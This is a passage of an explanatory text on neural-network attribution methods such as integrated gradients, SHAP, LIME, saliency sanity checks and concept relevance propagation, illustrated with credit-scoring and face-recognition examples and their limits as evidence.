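In the credit example, the baseline is a clean file, (0, 0). A fraction t of the way from the baseline to her file, the entries are (t, t) and their sum is 2t. Both gradients are 1 in the first half of the path, where the sum is below the cap, and 0 in the second half, so each averages 0.5. Each entry moved by 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between her score and that of a clean file.

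The baseline can also be (1, 0), an applicant who has the judgment but not the default. The judgment doesn't change on the way to (1, 1), so it gets 0. The default rises from 0 to 1, but the sum is already at the cap, so the default's gradient is 0 all along the path and it also gets 0. Completeness still holds because both files score 1, so the attributions should sum to 0. The result now measures only what the default added for someone who already had a judgment. The "but for" test for the default measures the same thing and also gives 0.

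The lender can therefore truthfully present either set of numbers. Both entries counted equally compared with a clean file, and neither counted compared with a file that already had a judgment. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution needs a baseline because people assign blame by imagining that the cause was absent. For image networks, they suggest a black image as the baseline because the network's score for it is usually near zero.

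The formula multiplies by the difference between each pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the photograph always scores 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, such a map could never highlight the ball. In Dillon's case, one question is whether shadow contributed to the match, and a map with a black baseline could not attribute any of the match to the blackest parts of a shadow. The baseline could instead be a blurred copy of the photograph or an average over many photographs, and each would change the scores.

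*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the members. Start with none of them present, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when each arrives. Then average over every possible order of arrival. For two entries there are only two orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to the judgment | Credit to the default |
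|---|---|---|
| Judgment, then default | 1 | 0 |
| Default, then judgment | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whichever entry arrives first raises the score to 1 and leaves nothing for the other to add. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same inputs have already arrived:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ].

S is any set of inputs without i, |S| is its size, n is the number of inputs, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

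If an applicant had ten adverse entries, each enough for refusal, every entry would score 0.1. Adding more such entries would lower each one's score further. A reader would be wrong to treat 0.1 as minor, because that entry alone could have led to the refusal.

The shares also don't show whether removing one entry would change the decision. A more lenient lender might refuse people only if they have *both* entries, so that the score is x₁ × x₂. Sarpong and Commey work through this formula, and from a baseline of (0, 0) both integrated gradients and Shapley values again give 0.5 each. But here both entries are but-for causes. Removing either one would get the applicant her loan, while the strict lender would still refuse her. An applicant deciding whether to spend money on getting a judgment set aside needs to know which rule applies. She could learn this from a counterfactual explanation,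 but not from the attribution, which is identical under both rules.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores to the same inputs. Suppose a bank lends the lower of two amounts, one based on income and one on the deposit. A customer's income supports a loan of $100,000 and her deposit supports $300,000, so she can borrow $100,000. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients give income the whole $100,000, because it is the lower amount all the way along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give $50,000 to each, since neither would secure any loan without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same calculation with plain numbers, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". If the customer wants to know what is limiting her loan, integrated gradients give the more useful answer.

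*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores inputs using Shapley values and ranked highest in the comparison by Sovrano and colleagues. Calculating these values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them.

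Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP has to fill the gaps. It can use values from other people's files, ignoring any connection between inputs, or it can base the missing values on the known ones. This choice can determine whether an applicant's postcode appears among the reasons given for a decision.

Imagine a model that scores 1 for applicants with a default and 0 for everyone else, and ignores postcodes. Half of all applicants have a default, and they all live in one postcode where no other applicants live. For an applicant with a default, the first approach gives the default 0.5 and the postcode 0. The second gives each 0.25, because knowing the postcode is enough to predict the default. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but the approximation they use for any kind of model normally follows the first. If the dispute is about whether the lender's formula used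 the postcode, the first approach is right, because the second would suggest that it did.

Experts sometimes defend these methods by citing theorems that only one method has certain desirable properties. Lundberg and Lee prove this for Shapley values. They require that the scores satisfy a form of completeness, that an absent input gets 0, and that an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes no less than before in every combination of the other inputs. But the theorem assumes that a way of filling gaps has already been chosen, so both answers about the postcode meet its requirements.

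Sundararajan and colleagues made similar claims for integrated gradients in 2017. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples. It also gives four sets of properties, each of which singles out the method within a certain class. A witness who testifies that a method is "the only correct one" should be able to say which properties the theorem assumes and why they suit the case.

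### Fitting a simple local model: LIME

LIME replaces the network with a model simple enough to read, which only has to match the network near the input in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar colour in a photograph.
2. Make many variants of the input with some parts missing at random.
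3. Run the network on each variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is higher the closer the variant is to the original.
5. Find the simple formula, one number per part plus a constant, that best matches the recorded outputs.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over all variants z, while using no more than a chosen number of parts. The number for each part is its score.

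LIME's result depends on the weights in step 4. The applicant's file has four variants, with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, so each entry gets 0.5. If the original file counts fully, the files with one entry missing count half, and the clean file counts a tenth, each entry gets 0.2. If the clean file doesn't count, every remaining variant scores 1 and both entries get 0, as they do with occlusion. The lender's decision is the same in all three cases, and the lender has changed only how much weight LIME gives to variants further from the applicant's file.

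LIME's weights are based on rules of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the fitted numbers equal the Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, is essentially LIME with those weights, but it also requires the formula to match the network exactly for the original input and for the input with everything missing. In the credit example, this requirement makes the two scores add up to 1, and the best fit is 0.5 each.

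Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can fail in two ways. If a network labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain this, because the colour is everywhere. If the network's behaviour is complicated even for inputs close to the one being explained, no simple formula will match it well. LIME can measure how badly the formula fits, and a reviewer who receives a LIME explanation should ask for that number.

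### Who can run these methods?

Some attribution methods work without access to the inside of a network. The user only needs to submit altered inputs and see the resulting scores.

| Method | Scores for the two entries | Complete? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0 and 0 | No | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Almost 0 each | No | Gradients |
| Occlusion, one part at a time | 0 and 0 | No | Answers only |
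| RISE | 1 and 1 | No | Answers only |
| Grad-CAM | Does not apply | No | Activations and gradients of a late layer |
| LRP | 0.5 or 0 each, depending on the network's design and the rules | Yes, unless relevance gets lost | Weights and activations of every layer |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 each from (0, 0); 0 each from (1, 0) | Yes | Gradients |
| SHAP, general version | 0.5 each from (0, 0); 0 each from (1, 0) | Yes | Answers only |
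| LIME | Between 0 and 0.5 each in the cases above | Not in general | Answers only |

Software normally computes gradients from the network's weights, but someone without access to the weights can estimate the gradients by changing each input slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the network. For a credit model with twenty inputs, this takes twenty extra runs for each set of gradients. It is rarely practical for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 values. Grad-CAM and LRP scores cannot be estimated this way because they depend on what happens in the network's inner layers.

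The kind of answer the system gives also matters. If a lender's system returns only "approved" or "refused", occlusion can't detect a change that brings an applicant closer to approval but still leaves her refused.

The scores can change with the choice of baseline, what counts as hidden and which variants count as close, so Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes an attribution to report such choices. The formulas alone are not enough to establish whether the scores are faithful for a large network.

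In Dillon's case, the sheriff's office could have tried occlusion without the vendor's help if the system would compare his photograph with any image the office submitted. An officer could have covered one part of the search image at a time and checked whether the 93% figure changed. A sharp drop when the officer covered a patch of screen glare, but hardly any when the officer covered the eyes or nose, would have been a good reason not to apply for the warrant.

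## What can be concluded from an attribution?

Before anyone interprets a saliency map, someone should check that it depends on the network. If the vendor of the face recognition system in Robert Dillon's case gave the court a map that highlighted his eyes, nose and mouth, a judge might well find it convincing. But an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a photograph, would highlight much the same places without running the network.

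### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two ways to test whether a map depends on what the network learned. One is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and make the map again. The researchers randomised the layers one at a time, starting nearest the output, until nothing of the training remained. If the map still looks the same at the end, it can't be evidence of what the network learned.

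In the other check, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a shirt might carry the label "boot", and trained new networks on the result. These networks memorised the shuffled labels of more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. They had learned nothing about the real connection between pictures and labels, so their maps ought to differ from those of a properly trained network.

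Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed under both checks, as they should. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers scrambled, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. The maps from these two methods looked a lot like the output of an edge detector.

Integrated gradients gave a more awkward result. In its map for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of the network's layers. But the plus and minus signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, became random almost at once. The researchers compared the maps from before and after scrambling using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The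 correlation fell to about 0 when they included the signs but stayed high when they ignored them.

The bird's outline is still visible after the network's weights are scrambled because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. This carries the object's shape into the map whatever the weights are. A computer comparing the signed numbers could tell the trained network from the scrambled one, but a judge looking at a heat map that doesn't show which values are positive or negative probably couldn't.

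### Is the scrambling test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods failed sanity checks because of the images used. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but an untrained network may respond to the same place because nothing else is there. Similarity between the two maps would then be weak evidence against the method.

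They therefore built tasks in which the correct map was known and an untrained network should give a different one. In one task, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one. On this task, then, the method does depend on the network's weights. The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but one clear example is enough to refute the claim that it never does.

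*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises a different problem. A "map" of random noise gets an excellent score on a test that rewards change, because it comes out different every time. Gradient maps are speckled, like noise, which helps them pass.

Scrambling the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so even a perfect method should leave the lake dark both before and after the scrambling. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with connections that bypass some layers, scrambling a single layer left the network's scores for its 1,000 labels strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should hardly change in that case, so it would score badly on the test.

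The choice of similarity measure can also decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents a medical image classifier with a built-in saliency map, compared the classifier's maps before and after scrambling all its weights. Cosine similarity, a common measure, was 0.963, where 1 means identical apart from overall brightness. But the highest-scoring tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. An expert who reported only the cosine similarity could say that the map does not depend on the network's weights, while one who reported only the overlap could say that it does.

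Researchers still use the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs it as a "complementary diagnostic tool", which seems about right. If the map of Dillon's face looked the same with scrambled weights, it might still happen to be correct, but it would be worthless as evidence because the court would have seen the same picture whatever the network had learned. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, so a method shouldn't get much credit for it.

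### Deleting what the map highlights

A map that depends on the network can still highlight the wrong parts of the image. Deletion and insertion tests check for this by changing the image and running the network again. In a deletion test, a program hides the highest-scoring patch, then the next highest, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should collapse early, so the area under the curve of confidence against patches hidden should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so confidence should rise early and the area should be large.

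In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied these tests to a vision transformer that labels breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They hid the patches in four ways. Three painted over the patch with black, white or the darkest value in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, removes the patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives the deletion areas, where lower is better, for three methods and for patches hidden in random order.

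| How they hid the patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method did about as well as random order. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so the network probably reacted to the strange squares rather than to the loss of what they covered. The figures from Poolpol and colleagues show this result clearly only for black, although they say that painting over patches with a fixed value generally makes the methods look no better than random. With white or the scan's darkest value, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout beat random order comfortably. Which of these two scores higher varies from row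 to row, but their margins of error overlap, so neither is clearly better.

The maps in the table each explain a single label. When the researchers averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three labels, the area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random. A reviewer should therefore ask which output a map explains, because a map for "malignant" may be informative even when a general map of the image regions the network uses is not.

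The classifier was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that an explanation should be faithful to a poor model as well as a good one, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the same methods would do best on a stronger model.

Looking at the maps would not have revealed any of this. On the example malignant scan, all the label-specific methods highlighted the lesion, although their deletion scores across the test set differed substantially. On scans without a lesion, the two best methods got similar scores with noticeably different maps, so a good deletion score doesn't identify one correct map.

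Deletion and scrambling tests can also give opposite results. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of photographs with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, yet guided backpropagation failed the scrambling test. Deletion tests can also be misleading when inputs are redundant. For the applicant with two adverse entries, deleting either one alone leaves the score unchanged, even if the attribution is correct.

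Some researchers retrain the network on images with the patches removed, so that images with holes are no longer unlike its training data. But this produces a different network from the one that made the decision, and the holes can reveal the answer. If a method always cuts out the outline of a dog, the new network can learn to identify dogs by the shape of the hole.

### Data with a known answer

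All these tests rely on guesses about what the network used. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) avoid much of this guesswork in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* by using ANDOR, a set of artificial datasets built from logical rules. An AND rule gives "true" if all its inputs are on, an OR rule if at least one is, and an XOR rule, as they define it, if exactly one is. Every example also contains dummy inputs that do not affect the answer. A network that is always right must have learned the rule, and a good attribution should never score a dummy above an input needed for the answer.

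The researchers tested 14 methods on 21 such datasets and trained more than 400,000 networks, including retrained copies. They measured how often at least one needed input scored below the highest-scoring dummy, counting only networks with perfect accuracy on held-out test data and giving both answers equal weight. This happened in 26% of cases for integrated gradients, the best method. The figure was 45% for Kernel SHAP, 46% for Grad-CAM, and 53% for the worst method, a version of LRP for transformers.

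This measure is strict, because one misplaced input counts as a failure even if the rest of the ranking is right. But the researchers read negative scores in whichever way suited each method best. A network can also give perfect answers while the dummy inputs slightly change its score, so some of the apparent errors may accurately describe what the network does. Still, the rules were far simpler than any real lending model, and no method got them consistently right.

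The attribution methods had the most trouble with XOR, where whether an input counts for or against "true" depends on the other inputs. One number per input can't represent that. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that such rules are rare in photographs and text, which would explain why the methods often seem to work there.

Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the scrambling test, came second on ANDOR with 28%, while Grad-CAM, which passed, came tenth. Grad-CAM was at a disadvantage because it is designed for photographs and these inputs were short rows of symbols. But an expert witness can defend almost any of these methods by citing a test on which it did well.

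Alonso and Carbó, of Spain's central bank, applied the same approach to credit in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (2022). They built artificial credit data in which they controlled how much each input mattered, and found that two popular methods differed in how well they recovered each input's importance. In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024), Clark, Zhumagambetov and colleagues at Germany's national metrology institute conclude that explanation methods are not fit for quality control and need scrutiny themselves.

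### Why the same attribution can fit opposite behaviour

For one common use of attributions, a theorem shows that no method in a large group that includes SHAP and integrated gradients can fix these failures.

Suppose three lenders score applicants on income alone. All three give a score of 1 to an applicant who earns $30,000 and a score of 7 to the average applicant, who earns $40,000. A complete method must attribute the whole difference, 1 − 7 = −6, to income, because income is the only input. The three lenders therefore give the applicant the same explanation, that her low income took six points off her score.

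Suppose she gets a raise of $5,000. At the first lender her score rises to 1.5. At the second it stays at 1, because the score doesn't change until her income reaches $35,000. At the third, whose model has learned an odd dip, it falls to 0.5 before climbing steeply to 7. The attribution is correct at all three lenders, but she can't tell from it whether a raise would help, make no difference or hurt.

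Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete. If there are several baselines, their average output takes the place of the single baseline's output.
- The method is linear. Here this means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function and baseline.
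- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever behaviour near the input someone wants to test for, the class must contain models that behave that way there and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

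Someone then wants to decide between two ways the output might respond to one input, for example "it changes" and "it doesn't". They may use any rule they like, as long as it looks only at the attribution. Let sensitivity be the probability that the rule detects a change when there is one, and specificity the probability that it reports no change when there is none, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

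specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A weighted coin does equally well. For example, a coin that lands on "it changes" 90% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. So if a rule is sure to detect at least 90% of changes whatever the model, it must raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some unchanging model.

The proof works like the example of the three lenders. We keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change the function further away until the attribution equals any number we choose. Linearity allows the same construction when there are other inputs. Two models that behave identically near the applicant can therefore have completely different attributions.

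Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to SHAP and integrated gradients because both methods have the two properties it requires. It does not show, as Sarpong and Commey say it does, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of desirable properties. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that plain gradients, which lack one of the two properties (completeness), can reliably detect a response to a small enough change.

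### How much does the theorem matter in practice?

The theorem is about worst cases, and the networks that people train might be less affected. But Bilodeau and colleagues offer evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models. They studied a very simple family of one-input models, a·xⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, the attribution has the opposite sign to the gradient between a quarter and a half of the time.

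They also ran experiments on five datasets of tables, including one on credit approval, and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 examples. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the network responded, and checked whether the attributions could have predicted the response. One task was to predict whether increasing the input would raise the output more than decreasing it, which is what a refused applicant wants to know. The other was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input.

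SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and every method was near chance on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the researchers tested single pixels and a reviewer normally looks at whole regions. The tabular results matter more for lending, where an applicant can change one input at a time.

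### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on enough altered inputs to answer it. To find out whether the output responds to an input, an auditor can pick n values of that input at random within the range of interest and run the network on each. If the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount ε, the network responds to that input.

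This never raises a false alarm. The probability of detecting a real response of at least that size is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is how far the input may move and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. Take L = 1, an input change of up to 5% and an output change of 1%. The fraction is then 2 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.4, and five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a detection rate above 90%.

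For a company with a fast model, 20,000 queries are not many. A bigger difficulty is that the guarantee depends on L, and people seldom know a useful limit on L for a real network. Without one, finding a change still proves that the network responds, but finding none proves less. The reviewer also needs access to the network, or must rely on someone trustworthy who has it.

The agency that scored CK could change her data and run the assessment again. This would answer the question that was asked and produce the counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice suggested.

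### Can an irrelevant input get the highest Shapley score?

Critics of Shapley values have a more basic complaint, which applies even when the values are exact. *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, describes a hypothetical college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. For honours students, the prediction is always 1. Among the rest, it is 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban ones, and 0 for students of any other subject.

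For example, the model predicts 1 for an honours student from an urban household who studies science. Her honours status alone guarantees this prediction, so changing her household or subject would make no difference. But the Shapley scores, measured against the average over all possible students, are 0 for honours status, 0.083 for household and −0.5 for subject.

The zero comes from effects that cancel out. The average prediction over all possible students is about 1.42.

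| What is already known about her | Change when honours status arrives | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.42 | 2 |
| Urban household | −0.67 | 1 |
| Science | +0.50 | 1 |
| Urban household and science | +0.50 | 2 |

The changes over the six orders add up to zero. If the predictions for arts students without honours were 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7, honours status would get the highest score, about 0.28. The predictions for honours students would all stay the same, so the explanation of her prediction would change only because the predictions for other students did.

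The critics call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. An earlier version of the article, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), describes a small decision tree in which the only irrelevant input gets the largest score, ignoring signs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no models with any number of variables.

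One could argue that a mismatch between Shapley scores and logical relevance is no defect, because they measure different things. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), the critics report this argument and reply that they can't think of any meaning for the scores that would not mislead people. They also quote an early justification of the method, according to which an input with no influence on the prediction would get a score of 0.

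The defence has some merit. The student's subject does affect the model's predictions for students without honours, and the scores correctly divide the gap between her prediction and the average. But most people who read "honours status: 0" would conclude that her honours status had nothing to do with the prediction, when in fact it determined the result.

### Inputs that move together

In the student example, every combination of inputs was equally likely, but in real credit files the loan amount and the monthly repayment rise and fall together. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, tested how much such correlation matters. They generated artificial datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one version and mostly weakly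 correlated in the other, with a typical correlation of about 0.2.

They then trained four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME and two methods that describe a model's overall behaviour. The rankings matched the true weights almost perfectly when the inputs were independent. When the inputs were correlated, the median rank correlation over 500 repetitions typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and the correlation was negative in some runs. Inputs that truly ranked in the top three sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

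However, the "true" ranking comes from the rule that generated the data, not from what each model learned. If two inputs carry much the same information, a model can rely on the wrong one and still predict well. An attribution that correctly shows what the model relied on will then disagree with the "true" ranking, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this from an error in the attribution method. A refused borrower needs to know what the model relied on, but a bank that wants to know what causes defaults shouldn't use an attribution to find out.

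Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting scores for groups of related inputs, such as those about past credit behaviour. This would keep readers from mistaking an arbitrary split between the loan amount and the repayment for a finding, though in a large dataset it can be hard to decide which inputs belong together. They also recommend varying the inputs and looking at how the output changes, which is close to the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues.

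### How often do methods disagree?

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. When methods explained the same prediction, the median rank correlation between them was below 0.5. With five inputs, a correlation of 0.5 could mean that two methods give the same ranking except that the first and third inputs are swapped, as are the fourth and fifth. An American lender that must list its principal reasons for a refusal could easily get a different first reason by switching software.

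Attribution methods can also disagree on images. *qZACH-ViT* shows several maps for the same network's prediction on one eye scan. The gradient and occlusion maps highlight a narrow region near the bottom, while the built-in map and a form of Grad-CAM spread over a much larger area.

Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes no sense to ask which attribution method is correct, because each follows from different assumptions about what importance means. This is fair if the question is only "what mattered?". But if the lawyer asks whether the applicant would have got the loan without the default, there is a correct answer, and methods that suggest otherwise mislead her.

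A single method can also give quite different maps for two photographs that look identical. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Robustness* that the network may be responsible, although people often blame the method. In one of their examples, adding noise too faint to matter to a person made the network misclassify about half of the altered images. Because a faithful map should change when the network's behaviour changes, the researchers compare maps only for similar images to which the network gives the same label and a similar score.

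### Inferences that hold

- *The gradient for debts is not zero, so a small enough change in debts would change the score.* The sign of the gradient also gives the direction, but neither fact says anything about larger changes.
- *The match score fell by ten points when an officer covered the glare, so covering it in that way lowers the score by ten points.* This is an experiment on the network itself. To rule out a reaction to the cover, the officer should repeat it with a different one.
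- *The model only multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so an integrated gradients score is the weight times the distance from the baseline.* For such a model, the attribution does predict what a change will do.
- *A copy of the network with random weights gives the same map, so the map is no evidence of what the network learned.* This holds even if the map happens to be right.
- *Somebody changed only the postcode and the output changed, so the output depends on the postcode for this applicant.* No attribution is needed to show it.

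### Inferences that do not hold

- *Income has a positive SHAP score, so more income would raise the output.* The score compares the applicant with a baseline and may not describe what happens near her actual income.
- *The postcode scored zero, so the model ignored it.* Effects in opposite directions can cancel, as they did for the honours student.
- *Debts scored highest, so paying off debts is the best way to get the loan.* A smaller change to another input may be enough.
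- *The map covers the lesion, so the network relied on the lesion.* Methods with much worse deletion scores covered it too.
- *The map changed when someone scrambled the weights, so it is faithful.* Random noise would also have changed.
- *The method came first in a published test, so it is the best one for this network.* The order depends on the test, the model and even the colour of the patches.
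- *Two methods agree, so the explanation is correct.* They may use the same baseline, or both multiply by the input and so trace the same outlines.

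## Can an explanation say what was recognised as well as where?

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Saliency maps highlight the eye region in three different faces, but they don't show what the network recognised there. The paper shows that the network put one person at 3 to 7 years old because of large irises and round eyes, another at 25 to 32 because more of the white of the eye was visible, and a third at over 60 because of heavy wrinkles and tear sacs.

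A map for Robert Dillon's match would have the same gap. If it highlighted the skin under his eyes, the network might have responded to the shape of his face, to his skin tone or to a shadow in the officer's photograph of a screen. The difference would matter a great deal to a court. Several newer methods are meant to fill this gap by combining the two families. They attribute the output to features inside the network, then show what each feature responds to.

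### Scoring channels instead of pixels

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to explain what GoogLeNet recognised in an image as well as where. They doubt that pixels are the right thing to score, because a single pixel means little and its value changes with the photograph's brightness. They prefer to ask whether a concept such as "floppy ear" mattered for the label "Labrador retriever".

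To score a channel, Olah and colleagues multiply its activation at each position by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, then add up the results. Grad-CAM does a similar multiplication but adds up the results across channels at each position, so it shows where a feature mattered but not which feature it was. In the earlier example with one channel for dogs' faces and one for grass, the Grad-CAM map showed only the face. If the gradients are the same at every position, the channel scores are 2 for dogs' faces and −0.6 for grass, so a reader can see that the grass counted slightly against "dog". Next to each score, Olah and colleagues put a feature visualisation of the channel and a heat map of where it was active.

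"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" labels channels with pictures rather than words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several channels for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and what surrounds them. If an expert's report called them all "floppy ear", a reader couldn't tell why one channel counted towards a classification and another against it.

The amount of information is a problem too. A layer has hundreds of channels, and Olah and colleagues estimate that checking every one that slightly influences one output would take hours. So they use a program to merge channels and positions that act together into a few groups. But the program has to form new groups for every image, which makes it hard to compare two decisions.

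The picture in an explanation like this may misrepresent the channel, or the attribution may be wrong about how much the channel contributed. Olah and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They trust attribution between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to simple multiplication and addition, but for layers further apart they rely mostly on their own experience. They also chose GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful, so the method may give worse results on other networks.

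### One bird, feature by feature

Concept relevance propagation, developed by Achtibat and colleagues, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network to the pixels. The new method takes each channel's share of the score, called its relevance, and multiplies it by 1 for the channel under study and by 0 for the others in its layer before passing it back. Suppose the score for "dog" is 10, and in some layer a fur channel receives 6 of it, an eye channel 3 and the remaining channels 1 between them. Ordinary LRP passes all 10 back and produces one map. When the fur channel is under study, only its 6 is passed back, and the map shows where the fur was. If no relevance is lost on the way, the maps for all the channels in that layer add up to the ordinary one.

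The method also needs to show what a channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues use real photographs, choosing those in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction rather than those that activated it most. For example, the photographs that most activated one group of channels in an image classifier suggested that the channels responded to white strokes in general, while the most relevant photographs showed that the network mainly used the channels to detect written characters.

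They trace one decision, in which a network labelled a photograph "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker:

1. They made an ordinary LRP map. It pointed mainly to the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but it didn't show whether colour or shape mattered.
2. They ranked the channels of one inner layer by their relevance to the label.
3. They looked at the reference photographs for the top channels and named two of them "dots", one "red spot", one "black eyes" and one "elongated dots and stripes".
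4. They made a separate map for each channel. The dots were on the bird's body, the stripes on its wings, and the red spot and black eyes on its head.
5. They added up each map. The dotted texture turned out to be the most relevant feature, although the ordinary map had drawn attention to the head.

The reference photographs for "red spot" were all red, which suggests that colour mattered, not just the shape of the stripe. The same channel responded to a red streak in the tail.

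This answers "what did the network recognise?" much better than a heat map does. But the researchers acknowledge that they chose the names themselves, and someone else might have called a channel "speckled" or "brown and white". The scores also have LRP's weaknesses, including its dependence on how the engineers built the network. And the program uses the same relevance scores to crop the reference photographs, so the photographs aren't an independent check on the map.

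An active channel can count for or against a classification, and its activation doesn't show which. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all responded to buttons and keys. For "remote control", the two for round buttons counted in favour and the one for keyboard layouts counted against. For "laptop", it was roughly the other way round. An expert who testified only that "the button channels were active" would leave out whether they counted for or against the classification, which the court needs to know.

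### Do the named features drive the decision?

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate the naming of units. For each unit, their program collects about 30 image patches that activate it strongly, feeds them to a second model trained to match images with text, and averages the results. An auditor can then type "palm tree" and find the units whose patches fit that description best.

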